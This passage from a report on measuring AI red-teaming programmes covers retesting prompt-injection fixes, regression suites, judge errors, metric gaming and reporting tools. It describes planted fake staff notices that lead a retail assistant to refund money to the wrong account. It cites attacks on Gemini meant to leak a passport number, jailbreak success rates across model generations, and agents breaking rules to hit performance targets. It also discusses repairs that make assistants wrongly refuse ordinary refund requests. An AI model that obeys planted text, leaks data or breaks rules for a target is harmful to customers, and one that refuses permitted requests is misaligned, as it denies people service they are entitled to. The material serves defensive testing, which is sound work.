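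*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a single-author report on software for testing agents, adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. Twenty clean runs would be inconclusive if the retailer wants to rule out a 5% failure rate. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in an agent's pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. That is about right if the earlier version's pass rate is already known to be 90%. If the team has to measure both versions, each needs about 200 runs.

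Bhardwaj estimates that checking 50 scenarios costs $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 for each complex run. In the report's experiments, tests that stopped as soon as the evidence was clear used 78% fewer runs. A red team can similarly save money by stopping a retest at the attack's first confirmed success. If the attack still works 30% of the time, the retest takes about three runs on average.

A clean retest can also mean that the test is broken. The search tool may no longer return the planted guide, or the mock refund tool may be rejecting everything. The team should also run the attack on the old build on the same day. If it succeeds in 6 of 20 runs on the old build and in none of 59 on the new one, the repair probably explains the difference.

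### Testing more than the original attack

Fifty-nine clean runs of one planted text rule out a 5% success rate only for that text. An attacker can reword it or put it somewhere else, so the retest needs paraphrases and variants that reach the same goal by another route.

Suppose the retailer had chosen a filter that looks for false staff notices instead of changing the refund tool.

| Test | Old build | New build |
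|---|---|---|
| The exact notice in the returns guide | 18 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 60 paraphrases of the notice, once each | 16 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| The same instruction in 60 customer reviews, once each | 15 of 60 | 14 of 60 |

The filter detects one notice but stops only some of its paraphrases and does almost nothing for reviews. The finding should stay open, even though the fix passed its retest against the exact attack. As with attack goals, trying 60 paraphrases once each is more informative than trying one paraphrase 60 times.

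Replaying old attacks nearly misled Google DeepMind in this way. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes training Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with the correct responses. The researchers first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself to try to make it leak a user's passport number through an email or calendar tool.

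| Attack method | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, which refines ordinary sentences | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor Critic, which also uses ordinary sentences | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which adds random-looking text | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The training data included attacks on the email tool but not the calendar tool. On the calendar tool, the repair helped against Beam Search but hardly at all against TAP. Shi and colleagues write that without the new attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness. They tested the model without the other safeguards in Google's products, so the rates don't apply to those products.

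Other repairs have generalised better. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave defences one example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy as training data. The best defence, a retrained classifier that screens incoming messages, cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on variants it had not seen. A filter based on text patterns cut the rate more than 15-fold on the original kinds of attack, but lost much more of its effect on the variants than the classifier did. Testing only the original kinds would have hidden much of this difference. The models are old, and nobody adapted the attacks to the new defences, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

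*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) also reports results separately for the attacks used to build its defence and for four other types. The defence kept the success rate of each of the other types below 10%. A team can copy this design by splitting the variants of each finding in half before the repair starts, with engineers seeing one half and testers keeping the other for the retest.

Developers' accounts are less informative about whether repairs generalise. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how an automated attacker found a new class of attacks on the company's browser agent. OpenAI retrained the model and strengthened the safeguards around it, but the post doesn't give the attacks' success rates before or after these changes. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained against GPT-Red, failed a sixth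 as often on its hardest direct-injection test as the company's best model from four months earlier. That ratio could mean a fall from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. It also doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker it hadn't trained against.

An outside tester can provide some of that evidence. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to changes in products, policy enforcement and classifiers. OpenAI then tested its improved monitoring against universal jailbreaks that the institute had found. OpenAI's engineers hadn't written these attacks, but they had seen them by the time of the test.

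### Refusals caused by a repair

A fix can stop an attack by making the assistant refuse ordinary requests that resemble the attack. Running the slice of ordinary refund questions on both the old and new builds shows how many more of them the new build refuses.

Suppose that slice has 300 questions. The old build wrongly refuses 6 (2%) and the new build 21 (7%). The new build refuses 17 questions that the old one answered, and answers 2 that the old one refused. The exact McNemar test used earlier for judge upgrades gives a p-value of 0.0007 for this split, so the repair almost certainly caused some of the refusals. If 200 customers a day ask about returns, the five-percentage-point increase would mean about 10 more wrong refusals a day.

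By the rule of three, a fix that caused no new refusals in 300 questions could still affect 1% of customers, or two a day.

Some of the questions should look like the attack. A real customer may ask for a refund to a new account because the old one has closed, and a genuine returns guide may contain instructions for staff. The correct response to the customer is to explain the rule and offer a permitted refund, so a flat refusal would be an error, and one that easy questions would not reveal.

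Shi and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their most effective added defence was a warning not to reveal private information, placed after the retrieved text. With the calendar tool, it lowered TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. But some users want an assistant to share private details with someone they trust, and the warning may stop that too.

Peng and colleagues measured refusals on a large collection of real user messages. Every defence increased refusals, though the retrained classifier increased them only slightly. The researchers suspect the increase was small partly because the classifier's training included messages from the same collection. The retailer should withhold its legitimate questions from whoever builds the fix, just as it withholds some of the attacks.

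### Turning a finding into a regression case

A regression case has to record enough for the harness to repeat the attack and decide the result without help.

| Part | The retailer's refund case |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The planted notice, the returns guide around it and the customer's question |
| Environment | A test customer and order, the mock tools' version, and a clean state before each run |
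| Judge | A rule that looks for a refund to any account not on the order |
| Number of runs | 5 a night and 59 before a release |
| Pass rule | The notice reaches the assistant in every run, and no run breaks the rule |
| Check on the test | The rule still flags the stored output from the original attack |

Braintrust's *LLM red teaming* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing software, advises keeping the input exactly as it was, including spacing, encoding, earlier messages, retrieved text and tool replies. Some attacks depend on small details of the input.

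But freezing everything can prevent a case from testing the repair. If the repair is a filter on search results, a case that hands the guide directly to the assistant will bypass the filter and keep failing even if the filter works. That case has to go through the real search tool. In attacks that take several messages, the attacker's stored third message may make no sense if the assistant's second reply changes. For those attacks, the team can freeze the goal, the attacking model and its message limit instead of the messages.

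The judge's rule should describe the harm, not a detail of the old software. If the rule checks for a wrong account number in the refund tool's arguments, and the repair removes that argument, the case will always pass, even if refunds start going to the wrong people some other way.

Running all 200 cases 59 times would take 11,800 attempts, almost six times as many as the retailer's nightly English run. Five runs per case take 1,000 attempts. They have an 83% chance of catching an attack that has started working again 30% of the time, but only a 23% chance if it works 5% of the time. Results from nights with no successful attacks can be combined as long as nothing in the target changes, so after 12 such nights each case has 60 runs.

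### Failures that are not regressions

If each of the 200 cases has a 0.5% chance of raising a false alarm in a nightly run, the chance of at least one false alarm per night is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%. Engineers who see false alarms on most nights will soon stop reading the alerts.

Ordinary software has this problem too. Bhardwaj cites research in which 2% to 16% of test failures in large projects were "flaky", meaning that the test can pass or fail with no change in the code. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that agent tests behave similarly, and that no comprehensive framework for managing this exists yet.

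Some of the variation comes from the harness. *ARIA* (2026) ran an agent five times on each of six scenarios to test the screens of a car's infotainment system. Runs that reached a verdict always agreed, and the differences came from runs that ended in an error or hit the step limit. A regression suite should label such runs incomplete and repeat them.

Judge errors are a larger source of false alarms for a red team. A judge model with a specificity of 95% would wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 harmless outputs. Where a regression case can be tested with a rule that checks the tool calls, the rule is much better than a judge model.

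Rerunning a failed test until it passes, as is common in software, is dangerous here because it could erase a real violation. An attack that works one time in ten will fail on a single rerun 90% of the time. The table compares some ways of handling failures when each of the 200 cases runs once. It assumes that false failures happen independently.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms if nothing changed | Chance of noticing one old attack that works 30% of the time again |
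|---|---|---|
| Any case fails | 63% | 30% |
| A failed case fails again on one rerun | 0.5% | 9% |
| A failed case fails at least once in ten reruns | 5% | 29% |
| At least four cases fail | 2% | 4% |
| A paired test finds a difference from the previous release | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Ten reruns remove most false alarms and almost no real ones. A failure threshold for the whole suite is a poor way to detect a single regression, because even an attack that now works every time would trigger the threshold of four failures only about 8% of the time.

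A threshold for each case can also be too lenient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a "flakiness budget", under which a test that passes 85% to 95% of the time is acceptable. That may suit a test of whether an agent finishes its work, but for the refund case it would mean accepting an attack that works in 5% to 15% of attempts.

The paired test runs both releases on the same cases and compares the ones whose results changed. If 11 cases newly fail and 2 newly pass, the p-value is 0.022, so the new release is probably worse. Wrongly recorded failures and changes in the judge or the harness affect both releases about equally, so their effects tend to cancel out. As with the anchors, at least six cases must change to reach the 5% level, so the test can detect a broad decline after a model update but not a single broken repair. The guide recommends looking for the cause of a decline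 by comparing how often the two versions take each action at each step.

The simplest remedy is to have a person read the stored output of every failed case. With one wrong failure a night, this takes a few minutes. If the output shows a forbidden refund, the case has failed, even if every rerun passes.

### Whether repairs survive a new model

There are few published figures on how often fixed AI weaknesses return. The closest evidence comes from studies that repeat the same tests on successive models. In these studies, newer models are often, but not always, safer.

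*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) makes a paired comparison of old and new models from nine product families, using 40 tasks with performance targets that give agents an incentive to break rules. The rate of serious misconduct fell in five families and rose in four. Only two of the rises were clearly larger than chance would explain, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT. The tasks involved no attacker, and nobody checked the judge models' scores by hand.

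*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* tested different model generations with the same 726 attack prompts and had people rate the responses. Attack success rose between generations for GPT and Claude models and fell for Pixtral and Qwen models. The paper's figures for the size of these changes are inconsistent, so only the direction of the changes is useful.

Overall rates can also hide large changes in one area. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models with software that evolves jailbreaks. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the jailbreaks' success rate fell from 83% to 2% on cybercrime, but only from 80% to 53% on misinformation. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in code written by language models, cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety unevenly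 across categories. If the retailer fine-tunes its model on polite customer conversations, it should rerun the whole suite, including the cases that seem unrelated.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* also found that, in three model families, the gap between working code and secure code widened in a middle version and later narrowed. Comparing only the first and latest versions would have missed this. A team that skips the regression suite for a minor release could miss a weakness that customers are exposed to for months.

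### Why the pass rate of an old suite looks too good

The retailer's regression pass rate of 95% hides a problem with recent repairs.

| Age of the repair | Cases | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a year | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 6 to 12 months | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| 1 to 6 months | 30 | 29 | 97% |
| Less than a month | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 190 | 95% |

Only 12 of the newest 20 cases pass, with an interval of 39% to 78%. The overall pass rate would improve even if new repairs stayed this bad. It would be 97.5% if the suite grew to 400 cases and the same number failed. The report should therefore group cases by both the age of their repair and their severity. As Braintrust points out, two versions can have the same pass rate and fail different attacks.

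Old test cases pass partly because old attacks stop working. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the methods generally succeeded less often on newer models. As with any fixed test suite, part of the drop may come from training against those particular methods.

Mitra's experiment shows how misleading old attacks can be. Attacks evolved against Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0% of the time on that model. Attacks from other generations, replayed on Gemma 3, succeeded between 4.5% and 6.7% of the time, depending on the generation. New attacks evolved against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time. A regression suite from Gemma 2 would have shown a large improvement in a model that was probably easier to attack. The evidence is limited because there were three runs per model and a second judge agreed only weakly with the first on which responses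 were harmful.

Removing old cases would make the suite cheaper and its pass rate more informative, but a team could also use this to hide failures. If the retailer dropped its 8 failing new cases, the rate would rise to 190 of 192, or 99%. It needs written rules for retiring a case:

- Retire it if the product no longer has the feature, if the policy now allows the behaviour, or if another case tests the same attack and repair.
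- Replace the attack if it no longer works on a build without the repair. The case then says nothing about the repair, but a new attack on the same goal might.
- Keep a case that still works on the unrepaired build, however long it has passed on the current one. It can move from nightly to weekly runs.
- Never retire a case while it is failing, unless the feature has gone or the policy has changed.

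The team should store each retired case with the reason, the date and the name of the person who decided to retire it, and rerun all retired cases whenever the model changes. Each report should show the number of cases retired since the last report next to the pass rate.

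## Choosing what to display, what raises an alarm and what blocks a release

The retailer's programme now produces more than a dozen figures. A few should block a release, and a few should trigger an immediate alert, provided the person alerted can act on the problem that night. The rest change slowly, so a monthly review is enough.

| Metric | Denominator | Owner | Review | Alarm rule | Commonest misreading |
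|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected connections that succeeded | Runs with complete network logs | Security engineer | Every run | One connection stops all testing | A run with no log had no traffic |
| Judge's shift on the anchors | Anchors rescored | Analyst | Every night | An alarm calls the analyst and blocks releases | A steady judge is an accurate one |
| Slice coverage | Planned slices | Red-team lead | Every run | A slice below its minimum blocks a release | An untested slice has a rate of 0% |
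| ASR on the fixed suite, by slice | Completed attempts, or goals | Product owner | Every release | An upper limit above the tolerated rate blocks a release | A low rate means new attacks will fail too |
| Regression pass rate | Cases scheduled | Release engineer | Every night | A confirmed violation calls the engineer and blocks releases | 95% is good, whichever cases fail |
| Wrong refusals | Ordinary requests tested | Product owner | Every release | A significant rise blocks a release | No new refusals in the test means none in use |
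| Forbidden actions on simulated tools | Completed attempts | Owner of the tool | Every night | A new high-severity action calls the owner | Every such action would have done harm |
| Service-level breaches | Findings confirmed long enough ago to be late | Engineering manager | Every week | A high-severity breach calls the finding's owner | Closed findings show how fast repairs are |
| Age of open findings | Open findings | Engineering manager | Every month | None | A falling median means faster repairs |
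| Reopen rate | Findings fixed at least 90 days ago | Release engineer | Every month | None | A low rate means good repairs, even if nobody retests |
| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Human-labelled violations and non-violations | Analyst | Every month, and when the target changes | New labels that contradict the old figures suspend the correction | High raw agreement means few errors |
| ASR on the fresh suite | Goals | Red-team lead | Every month | A confirmed new weakness opens a finding | A rise means the assistant got worse |

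### A minimum set for a small team

Two or three people can't maintain all of this. They could start with five figures:

- goals reached out of goals tested in each slice, with an interval
- planned slices that had enough completed tests
- judge errors, from a monthly check of its successes and a sample of its failures
- failed regression cases
- the oldest open finding at each severity

These fit in a spreadsheet, as long as the harness keeps the full attempt record. The judge check takes the most work. The retailer's reviewers read 136 outputs for their confusion matrix, which would take one person about four and a half hours at two minutes per output. If the target can run code or open web pages, the team also needs the blocked test connection from the first day.

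The team should next add what it can't reconstruct later. The anchor set comes first, because the vendor may withdraw the old judge before anyone has scored the anchors with it. A slice of ordinary requests should follow before the first big repair, while the unrepaired build still runs. A fresh suite becomes useful once the fixed suite's success rate starts to fall. Survival curves and hierarchical models can wait because they use data the team already stores.

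### Rules for a release

Before anyone looks at an attack success rate, the run has to pass three checks:

1. The network logs are complete and show no unexpected connection.
2. The attacks reached the target, a known attack still works on an unrepaired build, and every planned slice has its minimum number of goals.
3. The anchors have raised no alarm, the harness could read nearly all the judge's verdicts, and people have labelled outputs from this version of the target.

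If a check fails, the release report should show "no result" in place of the rate. The checks should come before anyone sees the rate, because a team has much less reason to look for a broken judge after seeing a welcome 4% than after seeing 18%.

The retailer's Spanish hidden-instruction slice has only six goals, but without the coverage check it would pass at a tolerated rate of 15%, because its upper limit is 11%.

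To decide whether a slice passes, the team compares the upper end of the interval with the tolerated rate. Using the estimate itself would let bad builds through on small tests. Suppose the tolerated rate is 5% and a build's true rate is 10%. In 20 independent attempts, there is a 39% chance of at most one success, which gives an estimate of 5% or less. Under the stricter rule, 20 attempts are too few to approve a release, because even 0 successes in 20 gives a Wilson upper limit of 16%.

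Suppose the retailer tolerates a rate of up to 15% on the English hidden-instruction slice. The measured rate of 12% and the corrected rate of 8.2% are both lower, but the corrected interval runs from 1.0% to 17.5%, so the result is inconclusive. The team should have decided before the run how to respond to such a result. It could delay the release for one larger test, release with the email and refund tools switched off, or ask a named manager to accept the risk until a set date.

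The larger test can use the same 400 attempts, with 200 goals tried twice each. If the judge again marked 12% as successes, the corrected interval would be about 2.7% to 13.9%, and the release could go ahead. The team should judge the second test on its own results and not run a third. A build exactly at the limit has roughly a 2.5% chance of passing each test, so a second test raises its overall chance of passing to about 5%, and further tests would keep raising it.

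The rule also delays some good builds. With 200 goals, it would leave a build with a true rate of 8.2% undecided about a third of the time. The only remedies are a larger test or a limit further above the rate the team expects.

The limit should come from the expected harm. Earlier, an altered guide reached about 400 customers before staff noticed it. At 15%, that would mean 60 violations, which might be tolerable for unwanted but harmless emails but would be unacceptable for refunds. If the retailer wants fewer than one wrong refund per altered guide, the rate must be below 0.25%, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 1,200 independent attempts with no violations. For harms this serious, it's better to require a check in the refund software and to block the release after any confirmed successful attack.

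### What people do when a metric becomes a target

Once a figure affects someone's bonus or release date, they have a reason to improve it by the easiest route. If managers reward a low attack success rate, the retailer's team could lower its rate from 12% to 5% (48 out of 960) by adding 560 attempts that never work to the original 400. Reviewers can detect this by running the same tests on an older, weaker build. If that build's rate also falls, say from 20% to 8%, the test has become easier.

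Easy attacks are also a problem when buying tests. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that many buyers struggle to tell whether a vendor can test how their system behaves or only runs packaged jailbreak prompts. OWASP, a nonprofit software-security foundation, published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* to help buyers tell the difference. Microsoft advises including newly developed attacks in each recurring scan instead of rerunning one fixed set indefinitely.

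Deadlines can distort severity ratings. If a manager downgraded the retailer's three overdue high-severity findings to medium, which has a 60-day limit, only the oldest would still be late. The high-severity breach rate would fall from 3 in 9 to 0 in 6 with nothing fixed. Counting severity changes on findings close to or past their deadline would reveal this.

| Figure rewarded | Easy way to improve it | Figure to show beside it |
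|---|---|---|
| Low ASR | Add easy attacks or drop hard goals | ASR of the same suite on an older build |
| Many findings | Report one weakness several times | Findings merged as duplicates, and separate repairs needed |
| Repairs within the deadline | Lower the severity or close early | Late severity changes, and the reopen rate |
| High regression pass rate | Retire failing cases | Pass rate of recent repairs, and cases retired |
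| Close agreement between judge and people | Label obvious refusals | Sensitivity and specificity on a random sample of recent outputs |

People can game the second figure too. To limit this, the engineer whose deadline is at stake shouldn't set the severity, and someone outside the team could read 20 closed findings each quarter. The way the figures work makes these distortions possible, but how often they happen in AI red teaming is unknown.

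### What existing tools report

Ready-made tools supply some of these figures. garak's *Reporting* describes the output of an open-source scanner, and Dreadnode's *Analytics & Reporting* describes the output of a commercial platform. Microsoft's scanning agent produces a scorecard to help decide whether a system is ready to deploy.

| Tool | Main figures | Intervals | Judge error |
|---|---|---|---|
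| garak | ASR for each attack and detector, success within k tries, grades from 1 to 5 | By default, from 30 results upwards | Included in the interval if garak has measured the detector |
| Dreadnode | ASR by attack, harm and disguise; tries per goal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft | ASR by technique and type of risk | Not mentioned | A warning about false positives, with no figure |

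garak's intervals are the most complete of the three, but where it has no measurements of a detector, it assumes the detector is perfect. That can be badly wrong. In tests by Erez and colleagues, the default detector for attacks that ask for malware agreed with the verifier model on only 21% of outputs. garak calculates its intervals by resampling, which gives zero width when no attack succeeds and the detector is assumed perfect. A clean slice therefore still needs a Wilson interval.

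garak also grades each result against a group of reference models, which its documentation calls a "bag". garak's *Calibration* explains that the relative score is

Z = (target's pass rate − average pass rate of the bag) ÷ standard deviation of the bag

where the pass rate is 1 minus the attack success rate. Suppose a target passes 55% of the tests for one attack, and the bag averages 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points. Z is +1, the point above which garak describes a result as much better than average, although 45% of the attacks succeed. If garak's developers then switch to newer models that average 60%, the same target's Z falls to −0.33. The bag has to change from time to time because old models make weak competition. The relative score is useful for choosing between models on the same day, but a chart over several months should show the absolute rate.

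For managers who want one number, garak can reduce a whole run to a score between 1 and 5. It takes the lower of the absolute and relative grades for each test, then combines them with a harmonic mean, which gives low grades more weight. For example, grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 4 but a harmonic mean of 2.5. The most important group of tests counts twice as much as the second group, and the score leaves out the rest. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that relying on this number instead of the full results is a security risk, and allows comparisons only between runs with the same version and configuration of garak. Upgrading garak will most likely worsen the score of an unchanged target.

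Dreadnode's charts show combinations with no data in grey, which is worth copying. The other colours are less helpful because they label severity by success rate. The retailer's 12% would be green and "Low", even if every successful attack moved money. The published bands also leave out rates from 80% to 89%. In the documentation's example, one harm category has only seven goals and another has three. Even if attacks reached all seven, the Wilson interval would be 65% to 100%.

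Microsoft lists several limits that matter for a release decision. Its simulated tools return synthetic data but don't imitate a tool's behaviour, and its runs contain only attackers, so the retailer would have to measure wrong refusals separately. Microsoft (2025) has since described additional checks for whether agents take prohibited actions or leak sensitive data.

### Guidance and standards

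Official guidance is more developed on statistics for benchmarks than on red teaming. NIST asks evaluators to define the quantity they are estimating and state their assumptions, which applies equally well to attack success rates. A second document, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was a draft open for comment until 31 March 2026. Both cover benchmarks, whose questions stay the same whatever the target does, but NIST notes in its work on red-teaming competitions that real attackers keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to particular defences.

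OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists a manual with an eight-phase method. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, the reporting phase covers attack success rate, recall, false-positive rate and success within k tries, and a later phase turns successful attacks into regression tests. NeuralTrust's summary doesn't specify whether recall and false-positive rate describe a judge or a defensive filter, and it doesn't mention intervals. The manual was open for public comment in July 2026.

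International standards are at an earlier stage, and a team can't yet cite a finished ISO standard for its release limits. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a project page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), shows that work on a red-teaming specification began in April 2025 and will cover how to document and report findings. In April 2026, Singapore proposed a related standard for testing generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). ISO lists that standard as under development, and its scope includes methods for interpreting results.

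Some guides rank programmes by maturity. cph-sec's *Continuous Red Teaming*, a community handbook, describes a level at which teams track average repair time and regression rates, followed by a top level where AI systems attack one another. The ranking is not evidence that better-run programmes have fewer incidents, though that is reasonable to expect. Testing this would require incident counts from many programmes, and the counts would be hard to compare because a team that checks every network log will probably report more incidents than one that checks none.
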